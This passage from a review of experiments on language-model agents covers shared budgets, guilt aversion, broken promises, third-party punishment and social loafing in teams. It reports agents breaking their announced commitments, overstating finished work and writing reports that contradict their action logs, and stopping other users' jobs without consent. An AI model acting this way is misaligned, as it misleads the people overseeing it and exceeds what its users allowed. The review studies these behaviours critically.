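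GPT-4o restrained itself even as king, but apparently to protect its own later income. In the runs Borah describes, it took about 15 dollars a round until the last round, when it took about 75 and explained that the pool no longer needed to regrow. Compared with taking nothing in that round, this earned the king about 6 dollars more and cost each of the other players about 19.

Human kings in the original experiment took 18 dollars on average. GPT-4o took about 17 in its first round, and GPT-5 took about 26. The people played only once, so they had no future income to protect. GPT-4o's similar figure therefore does not show that it held back for the same reasons.

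### Agents that serve different people

At work, an agent usually draws on a shared resource on someone else's behalf. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied this situation in four simulated settings. They used two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), two versions of GPT-5.6 (sol and terra) and Qwen3.8-max, though not every model in every setting. In each of 77 scenarios, they compared a team of agents, one per user, against a single coordinator that served everyone.

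In the first setting, 4 to 16 researchers share a computing budget that is too small for all their jobs. In one scenario, the jobs need 288 million tokens (the units of text that a model produces), but the budget is 100 million. In the second setting, four programmers need their changes tested and merged before a deadline, but there is not time for all of them. In the third, patients seek urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. An agent must move a routine appointment to make room and then rebook the displaced patient. In the last, personal assistants arrange a group order or booking in which one user has made a particular request.

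| Score, per cent (Paliskara and colleagues) | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of best possible value | 30 | 64 | 12 | 32 |
| Merging code: share of best possible value | 81 | 92 | 78 | 93 |
| Clinic: urgent patient booked in time, displaced patient rebooked | 71 | 84 | 65 | 74 |

In the personal-assistant setting, the coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. The agents in all these teams could message one another. Without messages, the teams sharing a computing budget reached only 7 per cent of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2 per cent with Sonnet 5.

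Different remedies worked in different settings. Adding a lead agent to direct the others improved the use of the computing budget at every team size. In teams of four and eight, a lead told to rank jobs by value outperformed the coordinator. The programmers' agents reached 97 per cent when they and a lead knew the release manager's priorities and the lead dropped the last change from the queue. At the clinic, firmer booking instructions raised scores to 95 per cent for Opus 5 teams and 92 per cent for Sonnet 5 teams.

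The personal assistants often placed an order before reading messages from the others. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 episodes and blocked the agent from ordering until it had read its messages. The agent honoured the request in 73 per cent of these reruns, compared with 46 per cent of reruns without the block.

Agents could overuse a shared resource out of loyalty to their users, without being selfish. Each agent received its own user's request and had no built-in shared goal, so an agent that spent the budget on its user's jobs was doing what its user had asked. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives this explanation for the depletion of shared resources. It adds that voluntary restraint will not solve the problem, because an organisation whose agents limit their use will soon lose out to others whose agents do not.

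But loyalty explains only part of the loss. In the computing setting, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about 4 to 7 times per episode. Opus 5 agents never did this, yet their teams still achieved less than half of what their coordinator achieved. At the clinic, many agents failed their own users. When Opus 5 agents missed an urgent patient's deadline, they had often booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. A more loyal agent would have taken the earlier slot, so these agents were too restrained.

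The successful remedies also left each agent working for its own user, but they added common priorities, clearer procedures or a guarantee that agents would read their messages. This suggests that much of the loss came from poor coordination. The comparison with a coordinator does not show how much, because a coordinator both serves everyone and sees every request. Giving each agent all the requests while still assigning it a single user would show how much of the loss remains when the agents differ only in whom they serve.

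## Guilt and anger as reasons for action

Economists use "guilt" for two motives. Some mean the dislike of being ahead, measured by the Fehr–Schmidt weight β. Corazzini and colleagues describe Gemma-7B's high β as a "bias toward guilt", and *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* estimates a similar "guilt parameter" for GPT-4o from its play in three two-player games.

The other motive is guilt aversion, which Pierpaolo Battigalli and Martin Dufwenberg formalised in 2007. A guilt-averse player dislikes giving others less than the player believes they expect. Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, use a version in which an outcome is worth

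$$U_i = x_i - \theta_i \max(0,\; E_j - x_j)$$

to player *i*. Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the two players' earnings, $E_j$ is what player *i* believes the other expects to earn, and θ is player *i*'s sensitivity to guilt. A player who gives the other at least as much as expected loses nothing, however unequal the result.

### Changing only the expectation

The trust game can separate the two motives. A sender has 10 dollars and may send any part of it to a receiver. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the receiver decides how much to return. Suppose the sender sends everything, so the receiver has 30 dollars. In one version the receiver believes the sender expects 10 dollars back, and in the other, 15.

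Inequity aversion predicts the same return in both versions, because the possible payoffs are the same. As in the dictator game, a receiver with β above one half splits the money equally, which here means returning 15 dollars, and one with a smaller β returns nothing. The best choice for a guilt-averse receiver with θ = 1.5 depends on the expectation.

| Amount returned | Value to the receiver if the sender expects 10 | Value to the receiver if the sender expects 15 |
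|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 − 15 = 15 | 30 − 22.5 = 7.5 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 − 7.5 = 12.5 |
| 15 | 15 | 15 |

This receiver returns 10 dollars in the first version and 15 in the second. Reciprocity predicts the opposite change, because sending money is kinder if the sender expects little in return.

In experiments with people, receivers usually return more when they believe the sender expects more, as guilt aversion predicts. But a receiver who already plans to be generous may assume that the sender expects it. Experimenters can run a stronger test by setting the expectation independently of the receiver's plans, for instance by telling receivers what their sender hopes to get back.

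No published experiment appears to have tested guilt aversion in language models directly, by changing what the agent is told the sender expects. The test would be easy to run, since only one number in the prompt has to change. It would also need a control, because a model might shift its answer towards any number it reads. Some agents could be given the same number as a guess by a bystander with no stake in the game. A guilt-averse agent should respond less to the bystander's number than to the sender's.

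Guilt aversion requires working out what another player believes, and some models can probably do this. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) tested 2,099 agents from four model families in two economic games. GPT-5 agents adjusted the depth of their reasoning to increasingly sophisticated opponents and outperformed people. But a player can also use this ability to exploit others, so it isn't evidence of guilt aversion.

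### What trust games do show

Most trust-game results concern how much models send or return, and neither amount shows whether a model acted from guilt. *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025) reports a "collapse" of trust in newer GPT models. A sender who expects a selfish receiver to return nothing should send nothing, so the collapse may reflect what these models expect of others. It does not show how they would treat someone who trusted them.

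*Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024) varied what the model expects as the sender, using a prompt that states the probability that the other player will repay its trust. A test of guilt aversion has to make the model the receiver instead and vary what the sender expects of it.

In early trust game experiments with ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard, ChatGPT-4 trusted and repaid more than people did unless it was given a selfish persona. But the models' reactions to a partner's moves and to rule changes looked random, although giving ChatGPT-4 a selfish or unselfish persona made its reactions somewhat more consistent. If an agent's repayments vary unpredictably with its partner's moves, the agent is unlikely to be tracking what the partner expects.

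Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, estimated how trustworthy 20 models assume others to be. They showed a model how much five receivers had been given and had returned, and asked what share the next receiver would return. A program then generated five new cases from that prediction and showed them to the model, repeating the process for 30 steps. Each step passes on so little evidence that the predictions settle on the model's own assumptions.

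People return 37.2 per cent of the tripled amount on average, so a sender who gives 10 dollars gets about 11 back. GPT-4.1's predictions came closest to the human distribution. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast predicted lower returns, while the predictions of Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 70B had two peaks.

These figures are predictions about someone else, because the prompt asked the models to imagine being a researcher and predict a receiver's choice. Yan and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 play the receiver. Its estimated assumptions predicted its returns only slightly better than the human distribution did, with typical errors of 0.119 and 0.127 of the amount received. A model that returned 37 per cent could be meeting the sender's expectation or returning what it treats as a normal share.

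### Broken promises

A promise raises what others expect, so a guilt-averse player should be reluctant to break one. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told an agent what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked for its actual move. Across six games and groups of three to five players, nine models departed from their announcements in 56.6 per cent of scenarios. The rate was 29 per cent for Qwen3-30B, 57 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 64 per cent for GPT-5 and 68 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

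This is weak evidence against guilt. The experimenters assigned the announcements, so the agents were not breaking promises of their own, and the prompt told them to maximise their payout. The overall rate also includes harmless departures from the announcements, such as catching fewer fish than announced. Agents departed from the announcement 73 per cent of the time when they could gain by it and leave the group no worse off, compared with 38 per cent when the gain came at the group's expense. That difference could reflect some concern for the others, but the two kinds of opportunity arose mostly in different games.

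In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five copies of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Llama 4 Maverick played ten rounds of each game. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, made its own public announcement and then acted. The share of announcements that agents broke ranged from zero for Claude in the weakest-link game to 98.6 per cent for Llama in a game about avoiding a crowded bar.

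The results for the diner's dilemma show why the direction of a broken promise matters. Five diners each order a cheap or an expensive dish and split the bill equally. Everyone earns 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. If only one diner orders the expensive dish, that diner earns 6.8 and the others earn 1.8 each.

Llama and GPT-5.2 agents both broke almost all their announcements in this game. The Llama agents announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one. This left the others better off than the announcements implied, so the formula for guilt aversion assigns the Llama agents no guilt. The GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. They also rated their trust in one another at only 1.0 to 1.2 out of 5, so they probably expected these announcements to be false, in which case guilt aversion would do little to restrain them.

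Claude broke every announcement in the first round of the same game and only 6 per cent in the second. Before the second round, the agents had seen what false announcements earned them. Shi and colleagues suggest that they were adapting to the payoffs or following a habit that depends on the prompt, so the drop may not be a sign of remorse.

### Why an apology is weak evidence

A language model can apologise without having any motive to avoid causing harm. Its training text contains many examples of people apologising after doing something wrong, so an apology is a likely continuation whether or not the model's behaviour will change. Guilt aversion also means giving up earnings to avoid letting someone down, and an agent can apologise without giving up any.

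Agents' statements often differ from their actions. *Empty Commitments* (2026) lists studies in which agents agreed to instructions and then broke them, overstated how much work they had finished, or wrote reports that did not match their own action logs. The paper itself is about promises that an agent has no means of keeping, such as a promise never to repeat a mistake that the agent will not remember in its next session.

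The absence of guilty language is also weak evidence. In most of the broken promises in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, the agents did not acknowledge the breach in their written reasoning, but that reasoning may omit some of what influenced their choice.

Signs of regret can still affect how others behave. In the prisoner's dilemma experiment by de Melo and colleagues, models saw a picture of their partner's face after each round. One type of partner looked joyful when both had cooperated and regretful after exploiting the model. Another looked joyful after exploiting it and regretful when both had cooperated. Taken together, the older models and the human comparison group cooperated in 55 per cent of rounds with the first type and 44 per cent with the second.

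The partner's facial expression was unrelated to how it would play, so an extortionate partner followed the same rule whether it looked sorry or pleased. An agent could therefore gain from showing regret without ever changing its behaviour, which makes regret least reliable as a sign of future behaviour when the agent has the most to gain from showing it.

Compensation paid to a partner the agent has harmed would be better evidence of guilt if no rounds remained and the partner would never learn who paid. A generous agent might pay even without having done harm, so the payment would have to be compared with how much the agent gives to someone it has not harmed.

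### Programs with guilt built in

Some researchers write guilt into an agent's objective instead of asking whether it is present. Nguyen and colleagues studied agents that learn by trial and error and contain no language model. They subtracted a guilt term from each agent's reward in a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best by cooperating but each can choose a safer option alone.

In one version of the stag hunt, two hunters earn 40 each if they both hunt the stag and 20 each if they both trap hares. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter earns nothing and the other earns 30. Without guilt, it is a Nash equilibrium for both to hunt the stag and also for both to trap hares, so a pair can get stuck trapping hares.

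Suppose an agent believes that its partner expects to earn 30. If both trap hares, each earns 20 and the partner falls 10 short, so the outcome is worth 20 − 10θ to the agent, where θ is the weight it gives to guilt. If the agent hunts the stag while its partner traps hares, the agent earns nothing but the partner gets 30, so the outcome is worth 0 to the agent. When θ is above 2, the agent prefers to hunt the stag even alone, and the only equilibrium in which neither player randomises is the one where both hunt the stag.

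The result depends on the partner's expectations as well as the agent's sensitivity to guilt. If the partner expects no more than 20, trapping hares disappoints nobody, so the guilt term cannot move the pair away from it. In Nguyen and colleagues' simulations, guilt-averse agents that kept updating their estimate of the partner's beliefs cooperated more than those that did not, especially when both started out unlikely to cooperate.

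Guilt can also make an agent easy to exploit. In *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023), agents play repeated prisoner's dilemmas and imitate successful strategies. Guilt lowers an agent's payoff after it defects, and some agents then switch to cooperation.

If everyone can meet everyone else, agents that feel guilty whatever their partner does lose out to defectors that feel no guilt. Guilt survives better when agents feel it only towards partners that also show guilt, although checking for this also lowers an agent's score. When agents interact only with their neighbours in a network, both kinds of guilty agent can survive in clusters, and cooperation persists over a wider range of score penalties. Guilt changes behaviour in these programs because it lowers the score that the agent learns from or that decides which strategies spread. A language model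 may say it feels guilty without this changing what it does.

### Anger on someone else's behalf

Anger can make people pay to punish someone who has treated another person unfairly. Punishers in a public goods game have usually lost money to the free-rider, but in third-party punishment the punisher is an observer whose own earnings are not affected by the unfair treatment.

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses such a game for the closest existing test of whether something like an emotion guides agents' choices. One player divides 30 points with another, either evenly or unfairly, with unfair splits ranging from 16–14 to 20–10. The observer has 10 points and can give up a set number of them, from 0 to 9, to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. Each observer made 60 decisions about different pairs. The observer reported how pleasant or unpleasant its feeling was, and how intense,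 after seeing the split and again after deciding.

The main experiment compared 1,017 people with 4,068 agents made from GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each agent received the age, gender and psychological test scores of one human participant. The models punished much more than people did. The odds of punishing (the chance of punishing divided by the chance of not punishing) were about 12 times the human odds for o3-mini, 35 times for GPT-3.5 and 45 times for DeepSeek-R1.

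People punished more as the split became more unfair and less as the price rose. The models mostly accepted an even split but often punished a 16–14 split, and greater unfairness made little further difference. Envy does not explain this jump well, because an observer with 10 points is also behind when the two players have 15 each. The models were less sensitive to price than people, and GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing cost more. Points were worth nothing to the models, but they were worth only 0.01 yuan each to the people.

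All the models except GPT-3.5 reported feeling better after punishing than after accepting an unfair split, as people did. Their reported feelings also predicted punishment more closely than people's did. But feelings and choices could be correlated only because the model has learned to respond to unfairness with both. Liu and colleagues therefore ran the game again without asking about feelings. The last column of the table combines their estimates for people and for each model.

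| Liu and colleagues | Correlation between unpleasant feelings and punishment | Increase in the odds of punishing when asked about feelings |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.19 | 2 times |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 170 times |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.44 | 11 times |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.62 | 5 times |
| o3-mini | 0.73 | 2 times |

Asking about feelings clearly changed what the models did. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models use emotion to decide, and that the link is not merely inherited from their training data. The second conclusion goes too far, because a question about feelings may mark the scene as one that ought to outrage an observer, and the training data contains many stories of outraged people who punish.

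Comparing the models supports this doubt. If the question made an existing emotion more influential, we might expect the largest effect in the models whose feelings and choices were most closely linked. Instead, across the four models, the effect grew as the link weakened, and GPT-3.5 had by far the largest effect and the weakest link. This is only suggestive, because correlations are hard to compare between models that punish at very different rates.

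In a control condition, another 66 people solved simple sums and marked the answers on the same kind of grid that others used to report their feelings. This did not increase punishment, so the extra step alone does not explain the effect in people. The question about feelings may still have suggested an answer, though. A better control for models would ask about an emotion unrelated to the split, such as how the observer feels about the weather.

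*Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used almost the same task with five models, including GPT-4o, and 54 people. Agents' punishment varied systematically with both how unfair the split was and how many points they had to give up to punish. These results are more favourable than those of *Outraged AI*, which shares two authors with this paper, but both studies found that agents will give up points to punish unfairness towards others.

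### Inducing sadness and disgust

Another approach is to induce an emotion directly and see whether choices change. People who feel sad or disgusted for unrelated reasons refuse more unfair offers in the ultimatum game. *Sparks of Rationality* found that Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, also refused more of them when these emotions were induced. Sadness also made the model give away more in the dictator game, as it does in people.

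To induce an emotion, the researchers either described it in the prompt and asked the model to adopt it, or mentioned no emotion in the prompt and instead added a pattern associated with the emotion to the model's internal activity while it worked.

Across the tasks in the study, prompting a model with an emotion usually had strong and often extreme effects. A model told to be mildly afraid never chose a gamble, however good the odds. It reasoned calmly from the premise that it was afraid to the conclusion that a frightened person would avoid the risk, which is closer to playing a role than to being influenced by a feeling.

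Changing the internal activity changed the tone of the model's reasoning. The effects on its choices were smaller and less reliable, but often more like those in people. Adding fear this way made the model gamble less, though it still took the size of the prize into account. The added patterns may not be specific to one emotion, since both sadness and anger made the model allocate more to people on welfare, whereas angry people allocate less.

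These results show that an emotion supplied from outside can change a model's decisions, but not whether an unfair offer alone produces anything similar. Researchers could test this by measuring whether unfair offers activate the pattern for anger or disgust when the prompt mentions no emotion, and then suppressing that pattern. If the model then refused less often but still judged the offers unfair, an anger-like process would probably be contributing to its refusals.

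## Loafing: whether agents do less when they work in a group

The games described so far measure how many points a player will give up for others. Team members also have to put in effort, and people often put in less when others share the job, which psychologists call social loafing.

In 1913, the French agricultural engineer Maximilien Ringelmann published the first measurements of how much each person contributes in a group. When men pulled on a rope in groups of eight, they produced only about half as much force per man as when they pulled alone. This fall in output per member is called the Ringelmann effect. It doesn't prove that the men were slacking, because eight people on one rope also find it hard to pull at the same moment.

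*Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latané, Williams and Harkins, 1979) separated the two causes, poor coordination and reduced effort. Students wearing blindfolds and headphones shouted as loudly as they could. In some trials they shouted together, and in others they shouted alone but believed that others were shouting with them. Poor coordination cannot lower the volume of a student shouting alone, so any drop in those trials must come from reduced effort.

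| Loudness per person, per cent of shouting alone (Latané and colleagues) | With one other | With five others |
|---|---|---|
| Others really shouting | 66 | 36 |
| Others only imagined | 82 | 74 |

Reduced effort therefore explains about half of the loss in pairs and two-fifths of it in groups of six.

In 1981 the same researchers showed that loafing depends on whether anyone can tell who did what. Students shouted hard even in groups if they knew the experimenters could always measure their individual volume, but held back even when alone if they thought nobody ever could.

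In 1993, Steven Karau and Kipling Williams combined 78 studies and found loafing on many kinds of task, with an average effect of 0.44 standard deviations. People loafed less when someone could evaluate their individual work, when the task mattered to them, and when they expected their co-workers to do badly.

### Other reasons why teams underperform

A team of agents can produce less than its members would separately even if every member works hard. Two agents may edit the same file and undo each other's changes. Eight agents may each solve the whole problem and deliver one solution between them. An agent may work out the right answer and then drop it because the others disagree, which is conformity. The task may also be too hard for the model.

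An agent may also stop because nothing useful remains to be done. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, most models contributed less to a common target when more of the group's members were Grok 4.20, a generous model. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped once the pool reached the target, when further contributions would have achieved nothing. GPT-5.6 Luna gave less from the start, which looks more like free-riding.

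Testing different remedies can help identify why agents fail to cooperate. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) examines agents that need information from one another and lose nothing by sending it. One intervention tells agents to request what they need, send what others request, and submit the task once they have everything, which should help an agent that is handling the procedure badly. Another pays agents for sharing, which should help if they are unwilling to share.

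### A loafing test for agents

Heo, Kim and Suh (2026), in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, doubt that human categories such as the social loafer apply to agents, because these categories rest on social and cognitive mechanisms that agents do not share. But loafing is defined by behaviour, so an experiment can test for it without assuming that agents and humans loaf through the same mechanism.

Such an experiment could copy the imagined groups of the shouting study. Suppose an agent checks 50 invoices for errors. In one version, the experimenter's prompt tells the agent that it is the only checker. In the other, the experimenter tells it that three other agents are checking 50 different invoices each, and that only the team's total counts. The agent's own invoices are the same in both versions, and the other agents need not exist, so poor coordination, duplicated work and conformity cannot affect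 the result. A loafing agent would open fewer invoices or find fewer errors in the second version. Its performance would recover if the experimenter added to the prompt that someone would score each checker separately.

Effort is harder to measure in a model than in a student asked to shout. Researchers can count the tokens a model produces, the files it opens or the tests it runs, but these counts also depend on how much the model pads its answers and how efficiently it works. Evidence of loafing is stronger if both the amount of work and its quality fall.

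*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) comes close to this design with a game based on Holmström's theory of teams. Each agent chooses one of four options, one of which is secretly unsafe, and only one particular teammate can find out which. That teammate can either earn 0.35 points by answering an easy question, or skip the question and lose 0.10 points to look up the unsafe option. After looking it up, the teammate can post an unsigned warning. Every agent then chooses, earning 0.15 points for picking the best safe option and another 0.50 if the whole team chooses correctly.

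If everyone helps and chooses well, each agent earns 0.15 + 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.55. If nobody helps, each typically earns 0.35, because the option with the highest visible value is the unsafe one. As the team grows, each agent still has one teammate to help, at the same cost.

| Per cent (Malenfant) | 2 agents | 5 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol: agents that looked up the danger | 100 | 97 | 96 |
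| GPT-5.6 Sol: teams that succeeded | 100 | 87 | 69 |
| Muse Spark 1.1: agents that looked up the danger | 48 | 27 | 18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1: valid replies | 44 | 19 | 13 |

GPT-5.6 Sol hardly reduced its help. Its larger teams failed more often because every member had to choose correctly. If ten agents each choose correctly 96 per cent of the time, all ten do so only 66 per cent of the time (0.96¹⁰).

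A selfish agent would have had a reason to help less. An agent that helps loses 0.45 points in total, so it comes out ahead only if the team is then more than 90 per cent likely to earn the 0.50 reward. In a team of ten, the other nine agents would all choose correctly only about 69 per cent of the time. Sol did not loaf, but it may have kept helping because it did not work out these odds or because it expected its teammates to be more reliable.

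Muse Spark's decline looks more like loafing, but it probably came from increasing difficulty with the game itself. The share of its replies that followed the rules also fell sharply, and it almost never earned the 0.35 points for its own question, an easy reward that an agent avoiding effort would have taken.

The smallest team had two members, so these figures compare small teams with large ones, not with an agent working alone. Agents also lose points by helping, so it is hard to tell whether an agent that helps less is loafing or calculating its payoff. To study that calculation separately, Malenfant used scripted partners that guaranteed success if the agent helped, and varied the agent's share of the team's reward.

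GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when helping would have left it with slightly fewer points, and always helped when helping would have left it with slightly more. Claude Opus 4.8 helped in 46 per cent of the decisions in which helping lost it points, and Fable 5 in 98 per cent, although both had understood the payoffs. Sol would therefore do less in a team that gave it too small a share of the points. It would be responding to the payoffs the researcher had set, and would do the same whether or not anyone could identify its work.

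### Eight agents that count as one

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, compared teams of people with teams of models that debate a question. They fitted the same curve to both, in which the efficiency of each member of a team of *N* is

$$R(N) = N^{\,t-1}$$

If *t* is 1, members are as productive in a team as they are alone. If *t* is 0, the whole team produces no more than one member would. The last column of the table applies the fitted curves to a team of eight.

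| Team (Bertalanič and Fortuna) | *t* | Efficiency per member in a team of eight, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| People mapping a crisis | 0.90 | 81 |
| People pulling a rope | 0.55 | 39 |
| People shouting | 0.49 | 35 |
| Models debating hard arithmetic problems | 0.13 | 16 |
| Models debating hard multiple-choice questions | 0.01 | 13 |

By this measure, eight debating models are equivalent to at most 1.3 models, while eight people are equivalent to between 2.8 and 6.5 people. The human curves are approximate, and the one for rope pulling exaggerates the decline that Ringelmann measured. The curves also include losses from poor coordination. In the shouting experiment's imagined groups, only effort could fall. Students who believed they were shouting with five others were 74 per cent as loud as when alone, which corresponds to a *t* of about 0.83.

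The larger problem is that efficiency means different things for people and for models. In people it is the amount of force, sound or work that each member produces, while in models it depends on how varied the team's answers are. A team of eight agents counts as two agents if they split evenly between two answers, and as one if they all give the same answer, even if each of them worked the problem out in full.

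Bertalanič and Fortuna explain the loss through correlated answers. If the correlation between any two members is ρ, a team of *N* provides as much independent evidence as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

separate members. For the multiple-choice questions, ρ was about 0.85 in debating teams of Qwen2.5-7B, so eight agents are worth 8/(1 + 7 × 0.85) = 1.15. Adding more agents barely helps, because at this correlation the total can never exceed 1/0.85, or about 1.18.

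The same loss appeared when agents answered separately and never saw a teammate's reply. On the multiple-choice questions, the fitted correlation among these agents was 0.93, which made eight of them equivalent to 1.07 independent agents. Agents that do not know they are in a group cannot loaf because of it, so most of the redundancy must come from asking one model the same question many times.

Discussion did reduce variety on the arithmetic problems, which is evidence of conformity. Thirty debating agents provided as much variety as about 1.8 agents, compared with about 6 when each agent revised its answer without seeing its teammates' answers to that problem. The debating agents still did useful work, since discussion raised accuracy from 10 per cent to about 26 per cent. Revising without those answers raised it slightly more, to about 28 per cent.

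The remedy also differs from the one for human loafing. Teams that mixed Qwen, Llama and Ministral models had less correlated answers, which raised the limit on the multiple-choice questions from about 1.2 to 1.9. Mixing models gives no agent a new reason to try harder. Bertalanič and Fortuna use Ringelmann's name only for the shape of the decline and state that they are not claiming social loafing.

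### Simulated peers with a wrong answer

Shehata and Li (2026) do use the language of loafing in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*. Across 22,500 trials, they gave three models tasks from GAIA (questions for a general assistant), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Multi-Challenge (long conversations). The prompt described up to five other models as having reviewed the task and agreed on an answer. These reviewers did not exist, and their answer was always wrong.

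Just two simulated reviewers reduced GPT-5.4's accuracy from 100 to 43 per cent on GAIA, from 100 to 23 per cent on SWE-bench, and from 98 to 9 per cent on Multi-Challenge. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy also fell sharply, to 59 per cent, but stayed above the 50 per cent line that Shehata and Li use to define collapse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no loafing by their measure, no matter how many reviewers the prompt described.

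The experiment resembles the shouting study, in which students were in imagined groups, but those students had no answers to copy. In this experiment, a model could answer correctly only by rejecting the answer its peers had agreed on. Low accuracy is therefore direct evidence that the model failed to resist its peers, but much weaker evidence of how hard it worked.

Shehata and Li also examined the models' written reasoning. In the case they highlight, with two reviewers, the reasoning was valid 68 per cent of the time but the final answer was correct only 23 per cent of the time. So in at least 45 per cent of those trials, the model did the work but discarded the result, whereas a student who loafs while shouting doesn't put in the effort.

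Two other results suggest conformity. In one comparison, listing the same two reviewers in the opposite order raised accuracy from 37 to 61 per cent with no change in group size. Adding reviewers beyond two also made little difference. GPT-5.4's accuracy on Multi-Challenge was 9 per cent with two reviewers and 8 per cent with five. Similarly, Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s found that increasing the majority beyond three people added little pressure.

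Their mathematical model does not provide independent evidence of loafing. It assumes that each extra unit of social pressure reduces the remaining accuracy by the same proportion. If every reviewer exerted equal pressure, the fall to 9 per cent with two reviewers would imply an accuracy of about 0.3 per cent with five. The model can fit the observed 8 per cent only by giving the later reviewers very little weight.

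Some failures may be closer to loafing. Shehata and Li distinguish models that adopt the false answer from those that passively disengage from the task, but they acknowledge that their design cannot separate conformity from diffusion of responsibility (doing less because others are present who could act). A control prompt that mentions the reviewers but not their answer would help separate the two, because any drop in accuracy could then come only from the reviewers' supposed presence.

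### Idleness that comes from training

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest case of an agent doing less than it could. It studied ReMA, a system for solving mathematics problems in which one agent plans and monitors a solution and another carries out the steps. Both agents are the same model with different instructions. In training, the model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the choices that led to correct answers more likely. The second agent learned to copy or summarise the planner's messages, and often returned a blank.

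Zhang and colleagues trace this to the way the training signal is divided. To stop long exchanges from dominating the training, ReMA divides the signal by the number of turns, *T*. If *Z* is the push that a turn would otherwise receive, its actual push is

$$g_t = \frac{Z_t}{T}$$

Suppose one exchange reaches the right answer in 2 turns and another in 6. Each turn gets half of its original weight in the short exchange and a sixth in the long one, so the weight per turn is three times as large in the short exchange. Training therefore reinforces an early choice that cuts the discussion short more strongly than one that leads to a longer discussion with the same result.

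The formula also makes the penalty per turn three times as large in the short exchange, so it does not support Zhang and colleagues' claim that the shorter exchange is penalised less when both exchanges fail. The division should therefore favour short exchanges only if they succeed often enough.

Their experiments give the explanation some support. Early in training, exchanges with a lazy agent had fewer turns than other exchanges. Removing the division reduced the laziness but did not eliminate it, so the division is probably only part of the cause.

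The researchers measured laziness by how much each message affected the next one. They blocked the model's access to one message and compared its predictions for the next message with and without it. If the predictions barely changed, the blocked message had contributed little. Both agents had substantial influence before training, but afterward the agent carrying out the steps had much less than the planner. This method can detect an empty message, but it cannot distinguish a helpful message from a misleading one, since both may change what comes next.

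| Set-up (Zhang and colleagues) | Accuracy on 500 mathematics problems, per cent |
|---|---|
| Before ReMA training | 75.0 |
| After ReMA training | 74.4 |
| After ReMA training, with a prompt against trivial replies | 75.6 |
| Apparently their corrected method | 78.4 |

The drop from 75.0 to 74.4 is a difference of three problems, so training may not have reduced accuracy at all. The lack of improvement, together with one agent's shrinking influence, is more informative. The corrected method removes the division by turns and rewards messages that influence later steps. It also lets the agent carrying out the steps discard its earlier work and start again, so the higher accuracy is not due only to less idleness.

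"Lazy" fairly describes ReMA's agent, because the same model contributed more before training. But human loafing is a reaction to being in a group, and it disappears when people work alone or when someone can measure their contribution. ReMA's agent became idle because its training favoured exchanges in which it did little. Doing less also saved it no effort, since both agents are the same model trained on a shared result.

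The training process did resemble an unmonitored human team in that it rewarded the result without checking who had produced it. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) points out that agents trained on a shared final reward all receive the same signal, even those that contribute little or do harm. In this case, the training program needed to identify each agent's contribution.

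### Low ability that looks like low effort

An agent may also produce little because the task is too hard for it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is a team only as strong as its weakest link?*, built a simulated software company with a product manager, an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a tester. They ran the company with ten Qwen and Spark models, ten times each, then checked how much of the required software worked and measured the agents' workload in tokens.

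The most capable model finished the whole project, and somewhat weaker ones finished part of it. Models not quite capable enough for the project wrote a lot of text and code but completed nothing. The weakest models also completed nothing and wrote very little, only a basic framework without the main content.

Token counts alone would make the weakest models look like loafers and those just below the threshold look like hard workers, even though both groups failed at a task they could not do. A test for loafing therefore has to use a task that the model can complete alone. This also weakens the case for loafing in Muse Spark, which gave a valid reply less than half the time even in a team of two.

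An agent's workload can also fall because of what a teammate does. When Xu and colleagues replaced only the tester with a weaker model, the engineer, still the same model, did less debugging because the tester sent back fewer problems. The team produced more code per token but completed less of the project.

Xu and colleagues found that when several team members were replaced with weaker ones at once, the losses roughly multiplied, so the team performed worse than its weakest member alone would suggest. For example, if a weak architect alone would reduce performance to 80 per cent of normal and a weak product manager alone to 70 per cent, the two together would reduce it to about 56 per cent. A manager who expected only the larger loss might suspect the rest of the team of slacking, but errors passed from one stage to the next would explain the difference.

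### Making contributions identifiable

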